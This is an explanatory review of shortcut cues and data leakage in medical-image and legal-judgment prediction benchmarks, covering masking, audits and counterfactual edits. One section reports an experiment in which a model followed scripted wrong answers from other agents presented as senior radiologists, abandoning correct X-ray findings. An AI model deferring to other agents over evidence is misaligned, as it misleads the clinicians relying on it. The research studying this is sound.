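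To measure the effect of individual cues, the team had GPT-5.4 edit the options while keeping the right answer the same. In 306 questions where the right answer was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, removing that difference lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. Models chose the edited wrong option 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.9 points less often. This suggests that models were more likely to choose an option if it was longer or more detailed, although the edits may also have made the wrong option more plausible. Accuracy also fell by 3.5 points when the team removed words such as "always" and "never" that made wrong options easy to dismiss.

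Among 1,347 candidate cases, Wang and colleagues confirmed only 9 in which a medical device or other trace of treatment risked giving away the answer, and rated another 48 as borderline. They counted a device only if it bypassed what that question was meant to test, so the low count is consistent with the many chest drains in the NIH archive. Exam questions are also a selected sample, so the count is weak evidence about cues in ordinary hospital images.

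Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 questions after filtering and repairs. Accuracy on this set was 26.6 percent with everything available and 5.2 percent without the image. The second figure is well below chance, which suggests that the filter favoured questions models get wrong without the image, much as B-Clean does. Such a filter can also concentrate faulty questions, since a model will usually be marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. The team classified 70 errors on the set by main cause, and the largest group, 29, came from problems with the question or data.

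### Whether a model ignores the image it has

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it is there. The same issue arose with sentence-pair tests like MedNLI, where one sentence could contain a cue that revealed the answer. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) describes an experiment that changed the other sentence to make a different answer correct, and models trained on both sentences could adjust their answers to match. A later study of more tasks, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that some models rely on the cue, depending on the task and the data.

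Overall accuracy can hide how often the image matters. In the earlier example, a model with 60 percent accuracy with images and 45 percent without might get 45 percent of the questions right both times and another 15 percent only with the image. Or it might get 30 percent right both times, 30 percent only with the image and 15 percent only without it. The image changes whether the model is right on 15 percent of the questions in the first case and 45 percent in the second. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese licensing exams, therefore reports these groups separately for its 2,579 image questions.

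Gu and colleagues' results contain evidence that GPT-5 used images. For 40 questions, they replaced the image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent, which they interpret as a sign of brittle reasoning. But a model that ignored the image would give the same answer both times and be right at most once per question, so its two scores could not add up to more than 100 percent. GPT-5's add up to 135 percent, so it answered at least 35 percent of the questions correctly with both images.

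*PathoJev* (2026) gives a similar example for two sizes of a pathology model. On PathVQA, a set of questions about tissue images, the smaller model scored 94.6 percent with images and 62.1 percent without. The larger one scored 95.1 and 86.2 percent. Another test paired each statement with one image that made it true and another that made it false, so the text alone could not help. The two models had almost the same AUROC on this test, 0.728 and 0.729, compared with 0.511 for a text-only control. The larger model was therefore much better at answering PathVQA without images, but about equally good at using images when the text gave no clues.

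Changing only the relevant part of an image is a more direct test. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used editing software to erase lesions from 219 images. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion alone. They asked nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, whether the finding was present:

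| Image | How often the models reported a finding |
|---|---|
| Lesion visible (original or control edit) | 83–89% |
| Lesion erased | 41–62% |
| Unedited image without a lesion | 9–31% |
| Blank grey image | 0% |

The models reported the lesion less often after it was erased, so they were responding to it. They also relied on something else in the image, such as the surrounding tissue, traces of the edit or remains of the lesion. Two specialists examined 36 of the edited images and still saw the lesion in 16. On the 20 they judged free of it, the models reported it 43 percent of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that imperfect erasing does not fully explain why the models kept reporting erased lesions.

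All nine models that Gurram and colleagues tested with blank images asked for a better image, in sharp contrast to the mirages that Asadi and colleagues observed. The nine models were newer, but their prompts also allowed them to ask for a better image, whereas Asadi and colleagues' multiple-choice prompts required an answer. A grey picture may also be easier to detect than a missing one.

### Wrong answers that spread between models

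Text from other models can also override what a model sees. Developers are building systems in which several AI agents discuss a case. In *Agents Catching Agents*, Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026) tested how cues affect such a group, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and the less capable Flash-Lite.

When the models worked alone, planted cues changed few of their answers. On 100 medical exam questions, changing the order of the options, the relative length of the right answer, or the number of words it shared with the question each altered 5 or 6 percent of Flash's answers and 9 to 16 percent of Flash-Lite's. A model may also give different answers when it receives the same question twice, and this variation could account for all of Flash's changes. Adding marks such as a watermark or a corner tag to chest X-rays also had little effect in the largest test, which used 834 images.

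The models were much more susceptible to other agents. When two agents gave the same wrong answer to an exam question, the tested model adopted it in 15 of 40 cases. It never adopted an arbitrary wrong answer from a single agent in 20 cases. The model also followed confident wrong answers more often than hedged ones, in 42 of 100 cases compared with 14.

The effect also appeared with unedited images. On 150 chest X-rays that showed a medical device, the model working alone correctly reported the device in 143. After two agents presented as senior radiologists said there was no device, it gave the wrong answer for 92. A false message from an automated screening system changed only one answer, although similar messages had a clear effect on exam questions.

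Another agent's answer, like a doctor's order in a hospital record, is often informative, and following two agents who agree can be sensible. But their agreement adds little evidence if both relied on the same cue. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues did not show that this happens on its own, because they scripted the wrong answers. Some of their image results are also fragile. When they repeated one experiment, about half of 417 cases came out differently, probably because a software update had changed how the planted marks were drawn.

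Warning the model that the other agents might be wrong reduced how often it adopted their answers from 64 to 37 percent on 120 difficult exam questions. The researchers also asked the model again without the other agents' answers and flagged any case where it had switched to theirs. When the other agents were right, this check raised a false alarm in 7 of 65 exam cases, because a model may correct a mistake after seeing another agent's answer.

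## Court judgments and other records written after the event

Judges write judgments to justify decisions the court has already made, so they explain the outcome on purpose, whereas the writer of a medical test question may give away the answer by accident. Researchers in legal judgment prediction still train models on judgments, usually after removing the verdict, and test whether the models can identify who won. They often hope to help people assess a dispute before it goes to court.

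### How a judgment reveals its result

Suppose an employee says her employer dismissed her because she was pregnant, and the employer says it was because she was often late. If the tribunal rejects her claim, the judge may describe each late arrival and write that she "failed to establish" a link with the pregnancy. If the tribunal accepts it, the judge may mention the lateness in half a sentence and describe at length a remark by her manager. Deleting "failed to establish" would remove the obvious cue, but a model could still learn that long accounts of lateness go with lost claims. That cue would not be available for predicting the outcome before the hearing, because the judge would not yet have written the account.

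How far courts shape the facts in this way is open to argument. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, acknowledge that the Court may fit its account of the facts to the result it prefers. They argue that the effect should be limited because the Court takes most of its facts from national courts, it has to appear impartial, and the parties seldom dispute what happened by that stage. These are good reasons to expect few false statements, but they do less to rule out selective reporting, since the Court may include a true and undisputed fact only because it supports the result.

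Stock wording can make the result even easier to recognise. According to Zambrano's *The Judge Variable* (2025), France's Cour de cassation, which reviews lower-court rulings, introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal and "alors que" when it overturns the ruling. Models by Sulea and colleagues reached accuracies of 97.0 and 98.6 percent on about 126,000 of this court's decisions. Zambrano suspects from these unusually high scores that the models recognised such wording. A cue-only baseline given only the stock phrases would be a simple way to test this.

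### Forecasting and classification

Researchers in this field use "prediction" for two different tasks. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), propose calling the task forecasting when the input existed before the decision and classification when it was written afterwards. Testing a model on newer cases than it was trained on is still classification if the texts were written after the decisions. Chalkidis and colleagues, for example, trained on judgments up to 2013 and tested on judgments from 2014 to 2018, all of which the court wrote after deciding the cases.

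Classification can help researchers find which facts and arguments go with which results, but it doesn't show a litigant how well a model would do on an undecided case. In 2023, Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, and only 12 (7 percent) did so, as Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) report in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*. Many of the others used the text of the final judgment, including the verdict. The few that made real forecasts were much less accurate.

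A real forecast also needs to be compared with a suitable baseline. Katz and colleagues predicted about 70 percent of US Supreme Court decisions correctly from information that was in principle available beforehand. But Zambrano points out that always predicting a win for the party that brought the appeal would be right nearly 68 percent of the time, because the Court mostly accepts cases where it sees a plausible reason to overturn the earlier ruling.

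### Human rights cases before and after the decision

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2016, Aletras and colleagues drew attention to the field of predicting court decisions by reporting an average accuracy of 79 percent on 584 of the court's cases, which concerned inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. The court had found a violation in half of the cases, so guessing would score 50 percent. The team removed the section of each judgment that announces the result, then trained a model on the frequencies of short phrases and groups of related phrases in the remaining text.

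The section that tells the applicant's story was the most predictive, with an average accuracy of about 76 percent, compared with 62 percent for the section with the legal arguments. Aletras and colleagues cautiously took this as support for legal realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. However, the same pattern would appear if judges decided by legal rules and then wrote the facts to fit. A cue can therefore distort conclusions about how judges think, as well as a model's score.

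The low score for legal arguments is also difficult to interpret, because 360 of the 584 cases had no such section. Aletras and colleagues explain that the Court had declared these cases inadmissible, which counts as no violation. This explanation cannot hold for all 360, because only 292 cases ended without a violation. At least 68 cases with a violation must also have lacked the section, so its absence alone does not reveal the result.

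Medvedeva and colleagues report another flaw. The input still included some of the Court's arguments that mentioned the outcome, which made the model look better than it was. An earlier model from Medvedeva's group corrected this and had an average accuracy of 75 percent across nine articles of the Convention.

To measure the effect of hindsight, Medvedeva and colleagues used descriptions of the same cases written before and after the decision. In roughly 15 to 20 percent of applications, the Court sends the government concerned a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them, together with questions, often years before the judgment. The team trained three kinds of model on these early documents and the same three on the facts sections of the later decisions. For each test year, the team trained the models only on cases decided in earlier years.

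The researchers scored the models by macro-F1. The F1 score for one outcome is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of predictions of that outcome that are correct and *R* is the share of cases with that outcome that the model finds. The macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all outcomes, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. For example, the simplest model's forecasts of "no violation" in 2019 had a *P* of 0.62 and an *R* of 0.53, which gives an F1 of 0.57. Its F1 for "violation" was 0.73, so its macro-F1 was 0.65. The table gives the range across the three models:

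| Year of decision | From the early document | From the facts in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.58–0.66 | 0.75–0.82 |
| 2017 | 0.64–0.66 | 0.78–0.84 |
| 2018 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.78–0.86 |
| 2019 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.79–0.92 |
| 2020 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.56–0.62 |

In 2019, the model that did best on the decisions was right in 92 percent of cases. The same kind of model was right in 65 percent when it worked from the early documents. Always answering "violation" would have been right in 58 percent. The two more advanced models clearly beat the simplest one on the decisions in most years but were hardly better at forecasting, so progress on the usual benchmarks did not carry over to undecided cases.

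The facts in the decisions were slightly longer, but cutting them to the length of the early documents made little difference. The early documents also give only the applicant's side, while the decisions include what the Court learned from the government. Some of the gap may therefore come from relevant information that the Court had not yet received.

The way the team combined the data may also have contributed. They labelled applications "no violation" if the Court had rejected them as inadmissible on the merits. The facts of those cases came from admissibility decisions, while the facts of every violation case came from a full judgment. A model might have learned to recognise the type of document, much as the COVID-19 models recognised the source of an X-ray. The early documents were all of one type, so they didn't contain this cue.

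The 2020 results don't fit the pattern, because the scores from the decisions fell to the level of the forecasts. All three models mistook more than half of the violations for non-violations. Medvedeva and colleagues compared the 2020 cases with those of earlier years by length, vocabulary, format and country of origin, and found no explanation. A cue that changed its meaning in 2020 would have this effect, but they did not identify one.

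### Employment claims in the United Kingdom

Researchers can rarely get documents written before a decision. British employment tribunals publish their judgments, but the claim forms and employers' responses are largely inaccessible. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for shortcut cues within the judgments and tried to remove them.

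The data covered 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments, since one judgment may decide several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. For each claim, the models received a description of a few words and a summary of the facts that averaged about 80 tokens. Language models had written both from the published judgment, with instructions to leave the outcome out of the summary. The models then predicted whether the claimant won, lost or had some other result, such as an order for more evidence.

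A language model, DeepSeek v3.1, read the judgments and labelled the 32,030 training claims. An expert labelled the 1,128 test claims. Two doctoral students specialising in employment law predicted the outcomes of the test claims from the same short texts the models received, and marked any text that revealed the outcome. At least one student marked the text as revealing the outcome for 289 claims (26 percent), despite the instructions for the summaries.

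All but one of the standard models did better on the marked claims than on the rest. The exception used only single words, so it could not recognise a phrase such as "claimant failed to". This comparison alone doesn't prove that the models used the revealing text, since the marked claims may have been easier in other ways.

The best model used the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases. DeepSeek, without seeing how the model weighted them, picked out 200 that seemed to reveal the outcome. Watson and colleagues used this list for three experiments:

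| Who or what made the predictions | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Model with all phrases | 62.3 |
| Model trained only on the 200 flagged phrases | 56.1 |
| Model with all phrases, flagged ones masked in the test | 60.9 |
| Model retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek, with five worked examples | 54 |
| DeepSeek, without examples | 47 |
| Legal experts | about 51 |

The model trained on 200 phrases beat the experts, so beating them is not evidence of better legal reasoning. The comparison also favoured the models because they had learned from 32,030 labelled claims how often each kind succeeds, while the students were expected to spend about a minute and a half on each claim. A lawyer with the full case file might score much higher than 51.

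### What remains after masking

The flagged phrases alone were almost enough to predict the outcomes, yet removing them only slightly reduced the model's performance. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use shortcuts when available but still find useful information without them. The remaining text may instead have contained subtler cues to the same outcomes.

The list of phrases was not reliable enough to rule this out. A law professor and a doctoral candidate separately checked 30 phrases, 20 that DeepSeek had flagged as revealing and 10 that it had not. They agreed with each other on 73 percent of the phrases, while DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67 percent and with the professor on 53 percent. Calling every phrase revealing would also have given 67 percent agreement with DeepSeek, because DeepSeek had flagged two thirds of the sample.

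DeepSeek left 4,800 phrases unflagged. If one in ten of these revealed the outcome, 480 revealing phrases would have remained, more than twice as many as the researchers removed. Removing phrases also cannot correct the other kind of hindsight, in which the judge gives more space to the facts that support the result.

The list may also contain phrases that are fair to use, such as "unauthorised deduction from", which was flagged as pointing to a win. This phrase may come from a finding that the employer wrongly withheld pay, but it may also just name the kind of claim, which the claimant knows from the start. If claims about unpaid wages succeed more often than others, a model can reasonably use that difference. Part of the 56.1 may therefore be legitimate skill, though part of the 61.6 may still come from cues.

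The differences are also small for a test of this size. With 1,128 claims, an accuracy near 60 percent has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, or somewhat more because claims from the same judgment are not independent. Comparing models on the same claims is more precise, but the 0.7-point drop after retraining could still be due to chance.

A more direct test would score the retrained model on the 839 claims in which neither student found the outcome. Watson and colleagues split the claims this way for their original models. If the retrained model did as well on these claims as on the others, it would be less likely to depend on obvious leftover cues, although the students could have missed subtle ones.

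Medvedeva and colleagues' results give some reason to suspect that subtle cues matter. Replacing the Court's account with an earlier document usually lowered the macro-F1 by 0.1 to 0.3, far more than masking did in the employment cases. The comparison is loose because the early documents also lacked the government's side, and the employment summaries were so short that they may have lost much of the hindsight before masking. Still, the 61.6 is a score for classification, and only a test on claim forms and employers' responses would show how much of that performance would remain in forecasting.

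### The judge's identity

The identity of the judges can be a shortcut cue, just as the hospital that took an X-ray can. A model given only the judges' surnames can classify the outcomes of European Court of Human Rights cases with an average accuracy of about 65 percent. The names may reveal the country, because the judge elected for the state concerned sits on the panel, and some countries violate certain rights more often than others. The result therefore need not mean that individual judges are biased.

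Medvedeva and colleagues left names and places in their data because, they argue, the judges know this information and it helps a forecast. They add that removing it would be understandable for a system that makes decisions. A lawyer estimating the chance of winning can reasonably take the judge into account, but the judge's name is a shortcut cue if the score is meant to measure how well a model applies the law to the facts.

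Zambrano examined the judge's influence on French appeal rulings about where children should live after their parents separate. The law gives judges wide discretion in this area. The data covered 18,937 rulings, one for each child, from 10,306 cases. Zambrano trained a separate model for each of 13 judges who had ruled on more than 300 children, and a general model on the rulings of all the other judges. The best judge-specific model reached an F1 of 92.9, compared with 82.6 for the general model, which was trained on at least 14 times as many rulings. French law forbids using judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions, so Zambrano replaced the names with dictionary words.

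The highest score among the 13 judges overstates typical performance. Each judge had between 308 and 824 rulings, and setting aside a fifth for testing leaves only about 60 to 165, few enough that chance may have raised the top score. Most of the judges worked at a single court, so a model that seems to learn a judge's habits may partly be learning about local families or the court's practice. Siblings could also inflate the scores if one child was in the training data and another in the test data, since they are likely to receive the same arrangement.

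Another weakness is that a language model extracted the inputs from the judgments, including whether each parent is fit and "invested" in the child. Judges may reach such conclusions while deciding the case and stress those that support the result. A model trained on one judge could therefore do better because it has learned how that judge justifies decisions, even if all the judges would have decided the case the same way. Taking the inputs from the parents' own filings would separate differences in how judges decide from differences in how they justify their decisions.

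### Forecasts from documents filed before the outcome

In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) collected 835,190 filings and court orders from 102,721 civil cases in 12 US states. At each filing, their model estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle.

To keep later information out, the researchers removed the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. They also compared each case only with similar cases that had ended before it began, and applied the same limit when calculating the past record of a judge or law firm. They trained the model on the earliest 80 percent of cases and tested it on the rest.

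The model predicted the correct outcome for 61 percent of the test documents, compared with 45 percent for always predicting a settlement, the most common outcome. The AUROC was 0.81 for wins, 0.79 for losses and 0.74 for settlements. When the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90 percent, it was right at least 95 percent of the time, but it made such forecasts for only about one document in twenty.

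A simpler model that used only basic information, such as the area of law, the types of party and the stage of the case, was right for 58 percent of documents. Adding the text of the filings and the records of judges and law firms raised accuracy by only 3 percentage points. Most of that improvement came in cases that were already fairly easy to predict, and there was none in the hardest cases.

These scores cannot be compared directly with scores from judgments, because the courts differ and there are three possible outcomes. Long cases also produce more documents and were harder to predict, so the share of cases predicted correctly could differ from the 61 percent reported for documents. Even so, the 61 percent figure is a better guide to what a litigant could expect than a score from texts written afterwards.

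Changes in the forecasts over time are a useful check for remaining leakage. If filings had revealed the result before a case officially ended, the model should have become more certain as the case went on, but among cases of similar length its certainty hardly changed. The inputs included rulings on earlier motions, which are fair to use because the parties already know about them when the forecast is made.

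Information about judges and law firms added little in this study, which appears to conflict with Zambrano's result. American civil cases cover many areas of law, some with less room for discretion than French custody disputes. Lera and colleagues also summarised each judge by experience and past win rates instead of training a separate model for each one. They add that the judge's influence may already show in how similar cases ended, so their result does not rule out that judges make a difference.

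### Cases whose true outcome nobody knows

The outcome labels in court records can also mislead a model. Lera and colleagues treated settlement as a separate outcome, while Watson and colleagues counted settled and withdrawn claims as losses, so a claimant who accepted a good offer would count as having lost. A model could do well on those labels by recognising claims that tend to settle, without learning which ones a tribunal would reject.

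Neither choice reveals how a court would have ruled. In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, Steging and Zbiegień (2025) call such labels indeterminate, because someone intervened and prevented the outcome of interest. In their bail example, nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. A model that treats jailed defendants as if they had failed to return learns to repeat past detention decisions. Leaving them out does not solve the problem, because judges do not choose whom to detain at random.

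Steging and Zbiegień tested how much the treatment of such labels matters in predicting decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. A seven-judge Chamber decides most cases, and a few go on to the 17-judge Grand Chamber. The researchers wanted to predict Grand Chamber decisions, so they treated Chamber outcomes as uncertain and compared nine ways of using them in training. They scored the models by a correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

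Models trained the usual way, on the Chamber's decisions as they stood, scored −5 on average on Grand Chamber cases. Models trained only on Grand Chamber cases scored 19, or 23 when cases resembling the Chamber's were given more weight. The test had only 34 cases, and scores varied widely between training sets, so the results don't establish which method is best.

Steging and Zbiegień state that the inputs were facts the Court wrote after its ruling. The usual practice still scored only 14 on Chamber cases. An account written with hindsight therefore does not always make the outcome easy for a model to find, at least in these fair-trial cases and with this kind of model.

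### Staff decisions and memorised cases

Records outside the courtroom also reveal more about the outcome as officials add to them. Medvedeva and colleagues describe an experiment in which Branting and colleagues predicted whether the bar association would investigate misconduct complaints against American lawyers. Using only the text of the complaint, the best model had an F1 of 0.52, averaged across outcomes and weighted by their frequency. Adding details such as the lawyer's history raised it to 0.55, and adding the codes that intake staff had assigned to the allegations raised it to 0.70. Like a doctor's order, these codes exist before the final decision but already reflect a professional's judgement.

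Kapoor and colleagues write that leakage affects hundreds of papers across scientific fields. Leakage can come from data other than text, such as the patient ID numbers that predicted cancer in the KDD Cup.

Large language models may also have read the judgments, or commentary on them, during training. Kapoor and colleagues cite an informal check of GPT-4 on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The model solved all ten easy problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised solutions. Masking phrases in a judgment would not prevent a model from recognising a case by its facts. In the employment study, DeepSeek scored lower than the simple phrase model, so it probably gained little from any memory of the cases. Researchers can rule out memorised verdicts by recording a model's forecasts before the courts decide the cases.

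## How to detect that a model relies on a cue

In the employment tribunal experiments, 200 revealing phrases were enough for a fairly good score, but the full model's score hardly depended on them. Researchers who report a shortcut may therefore have found that the cue is present in the data, that it is enough on its own for a fairly good score, or that a particular model uses it.

Chest drains show the difference between a cue that is present, one that is sufficient and one that a model uses. The cue is present if drains are visible in the X-rays and more common in patients with a collapsed lung. It is sufficient if a model given only whether there is a drain scores nearly as well as one given the whole X-ray. A particular model uses the cue if its predictions change when the drain is removed from the image and the lung is left unchanged. A model can use a cue only if it is present, but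 many models don't use cues that are present.

### Auditing the data before training

A dataset audit needs the records, their labels and a list of attributes such as the scanner, the clinic or the patient's age, but not a diagnostic model. G-AUDIT, an audit tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), a method for images, to text and tables. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) explains how G-AUDIT works. The Jerusalem Post reported on the tool in August 2026 in *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*.

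The tool calculates two numbers for each attribute. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is based on mutual information, *H*(label) − *H*(label | attribute), which is the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains after learning the attribute. In the invented dataset where a disease affects 50 percent of patients at one hospital and 5 percent at the other, the uncertainty is 0.85 bits without knowing the hospital and 0.64 bits with it. Knowing the hospital therefore removes 0.21 bits of uncertainty, compared with the 1 bit in a fair coin toss. Drenkow and colleagues adjust the result for chance and rescale it so that an attribute that always matches the label has a utility of 1.

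Detectability measures how well software can read the attribute from the input. The researchers train a network to predict the attribute, apply it to held-out records and compare its predictions with the true values. If the disease changes the image, the network might guess the attribute by recognising the disease, so they train a separate network on the records with each label. Perlich and colleagues similarly used only the spots that were not cancer when they predicted patient ID ranges.

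Drenkow and colleagues audited 25,331 skin images from the ISIC 2019 collection, leaving out those with missing attributes. The task was to separate malignant from benign conditions:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
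| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The networks could still detect each image's original height and width after the researchers had shrunk every image to the same size. These dimensions probably indicate the camera or the clinic.

A utility of 0.05 can correspond to a large drop in performance. To express this in a more familiar measure, the team added to the images an artificial mark that agreed with the label to a similar degree, and trained a model on them. When they reversed the association in the test images, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. That is close to a worst case, since few hospitals would reverse an association completely.

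High utility and high detectability together prove that the cue is present, but not that it is illegitimate. In intensive-care data, the easily detectable attributes included ventilator use, which partly reflects how ill the patient is. Drenkow and colleagues leave experts to decide whether such an attribute is a reasonable input.

The audit can also miss a cue that nobody has recorded. The researchers write that their tool would automatically find cues such as chest drains, but someone must first list which X-rays show a drain. The NIH archive originally had no such list.

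### Cue-only baselines and masking

A cue-only baseline tests whether the cue alone is enough to predict the label. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, removed the breast from mammograms, leaving only the markers that show the side and angle of the view. A network trained on these images reached an AUROC of 0.691 on exams from Washington University in St. Louis and 0.542 on exams from a British collection. In the St. Louis test data, 2.7 percent of images without a marker showed cancer, compared with 1.2 percent of those with one, so a missing marker was also a cue.

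Masking can also test a model that already exists. Cutting off hospital data before the first treatment order and removing the images from medical exam questions are versions of this test. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, applied it to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish archive. They blacked out either the lungs or everything except the lungs, following the outline of the lungs in some versions and a rectangle around them in others. They then trained a network on each version and tested it on all of them. For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, the network trained on complete X-rays had these scores:

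| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Lungs removed along their outline | 0.86 |
| Only the lungs, along their outline | 0.47 |
| Only the rectangle around the lungs | 0.91 |

The score of 0.86 is stronger evidence than the 0.47. The network had never seen X-rays with large black areas and might score low on them for that reason alone, but unfamiliar images are a poor explanation for a high score.

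The outline of the blacked-out lung may itself contain information, because fluid can change the lung's shape. Removing the whole rectangle avoids this problem. Networks trained and tested on X-rays without the rectangle still scored at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia, so the rest of the image was enough for a good score. Masking does not show whether the cue is a trace of the hospital's routine or a real sign of illness elsewhere in the body.

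The network trained on images without the rectangle containing the lungs scored only 0.58 for effusion on X-rays from the NIH, compared with 0.72 for the network trained on complete images. The first network may have relied on cues specific to PadChest. But it may also have scored poorly because the NIH images included lungs, which were missing from its training images.

Photographs of the eye gave a more reassuring result. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Sourget and colleagues trained and tested networks on photographs with the disc removed. The networks scored 0.58 when the disc was removed along its outline and 0.44 when a rectangle was removed, compared with 0.68 for complete photographs. However, the size of a mask can also become a cue. When the team enlarged the visible area around the disc in only one of the two diagnostic groups, the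 network trained on discs alone reached an AUROC of 1.0 at the smallest enlargement, although disc size is not in itself a sign of glaucoma.

### Subgroups and balanced test sets

Researchers can split the test data by the cue and calculate the AUROC within each part, because a cue cannot help a model rank patients who all share it. They can also choose test patients so that the cue is equally common in those with and without the disease, as Badgeley and colleagues did for hip fractures.

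Tsue and colleagues compared screening mammograms, which are for women without symptoms, with diagnostic ones, which follow up a suspicion. In the St. Louis test data, 0.9 percent of screening exams and 10.2 percent of diagnostic exams showed cancer. The model's AUROC was 0.861 for screening exams and 0.862 for diagnostic exams, but 0.903 for the two combined.

As in the two-hospital example, the pooled AUROC also counts mixed pairs, here with one exam of each type. The numbers of exams in the test set give these shares:

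| Exam with cancer | Exam without cancer | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Diagnostic | 15% |
| Screening | Screening | 19% |
| Diagnostic | Screening | 61% |
| Screening | Diagnostic | 5% |

The model correctly ranked about 86 percent of the pairs within each exam type. To reach 0.903 overall, it must have correctly ranked about 92 percent of the mixed pairs. It tended to give diagnostic exams higher scores, whether or not there was cancer. This helps with mixed pairs where the cancer is in the diagnostic exam, which make up 61 percent of all pairs, and hurts with those where the cancer is in the other exam, which make up only 5 percent.

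Tsue and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation. Their model had an AUROC of 0.70 on each of two datasets, one with 20 percent positive cases and the other with 80 percent. When they raised all its scores on the second dataset by a large amount, the pooled AUROC was 0.85. Raising the scores in a group where the disease is rarer lowers the pooled AUROC.

A pooled score higher than every subgroup score is a clear sign that the model is distinguishing between groups as well as between patients. The radiologist already knows the type of exam, so distinguishing between exam types adds nothing for a clinic that only does screening, and the relevant score for that clinic is 0.861.

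A model can rely on the cue without showing this pattern. A later version had an AUROC of 0.925 on exams from the older scanner, 0.860 on those from the newer one and 0.882 on both combined, so the pooled score was unremarkable. But the model generally gave higher scores to exams from the newer scanner, where cancer was more common. Tsue and colleagues measured this by comparing cancers from the newer scanner with cancer-free exams from the older one, and then doing the reverse. The AUROC was higher in the first comparison, by 0.083 for the St. Louis exams and 0.102 for the British ones. The St. Louis figure is uncertain because only 14 of its cancers came from the older scanner.

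The cue can also be part of the disease. Some models predict gene mutations from microscope images of tumours. University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* describes a 2026 study of more than 8,000 samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. A model that seems to detect a mutation in the BRAF gene may instead detect microsatellite instability, a result of faulty DNA repair that often accompanies the mutation. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested models within one group at a time, such as only tumours with this instability or only high-grade breast cancers.

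The same study compared the models with a simple baseline, the tumour grade that pathologists already assign. For some tasks, predictions from the grade were about 75 percent accurate, while the models reached just over 80 percent.

A model that scores lower within subgroups may still have learned something besides the cue. In *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning*, a network predicted BRAF mutations with an AUROC of 0.73 among tumours with microsatellite instability and 0.66 among those without. The researchers did not consider the second result good enough to call the mutation predictable, and it varied a lot between repetitions. But microsatellite instability cannot explain an AUROC above 0.5 in the first group, where every tumour has it, so the network may have found another feature linked to the mutation.

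Patients in different subgroups also differ in ways other than the cue. For example, those with a drain may have a larger pneumothorax, which is easier to see. To isolate the cue's effect, researchers need to change the cue while keeping the patient the same.

### Editing the cue

In a counterfactual edit, researchers add or remove the cue and compare the model's predictions for the two versions. The photographs of moles with and without surgical ink are a physical example. A pacemaker is harder to remove from an X-ray, so researchers use image generators for that edit.

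In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) edit pacemakers and chest drains in X-rays, and rulers in skin photographs. Their program adds noise to an image and then removes it step by step, while a separate classifier steers the result towards an image without the cue. It also limits the changes to a small area. The difference between the diagnostic model's predictions for the original and edited images measures how much the model relies on the cue.

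Weng and colleagues validate the method by training models on data in which 50, 75 or 100 percent of the positive cases have the cue. If the edit works as intended, it should change the predictions most for the model trained on the strongest association. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses ten levels of association between pleural effusion and the view from which the X-ray was taken. Comparing each X-ray with its edited copy exposed shortcuts that accuracy measures did not reveal.

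If a prediction changes when only the cue is changed, that proves this model uses the cue, but it is hard to change only the cue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) says that an edited image should look real and ideally differ from the original in a single concept. According to *RoentMod* (2025), some text-guided generators invent details, and radiologists have not evaluated their images. Researchers therefore also need control edits that leave the cue unchanged, like those in the experiment that erased lesions.

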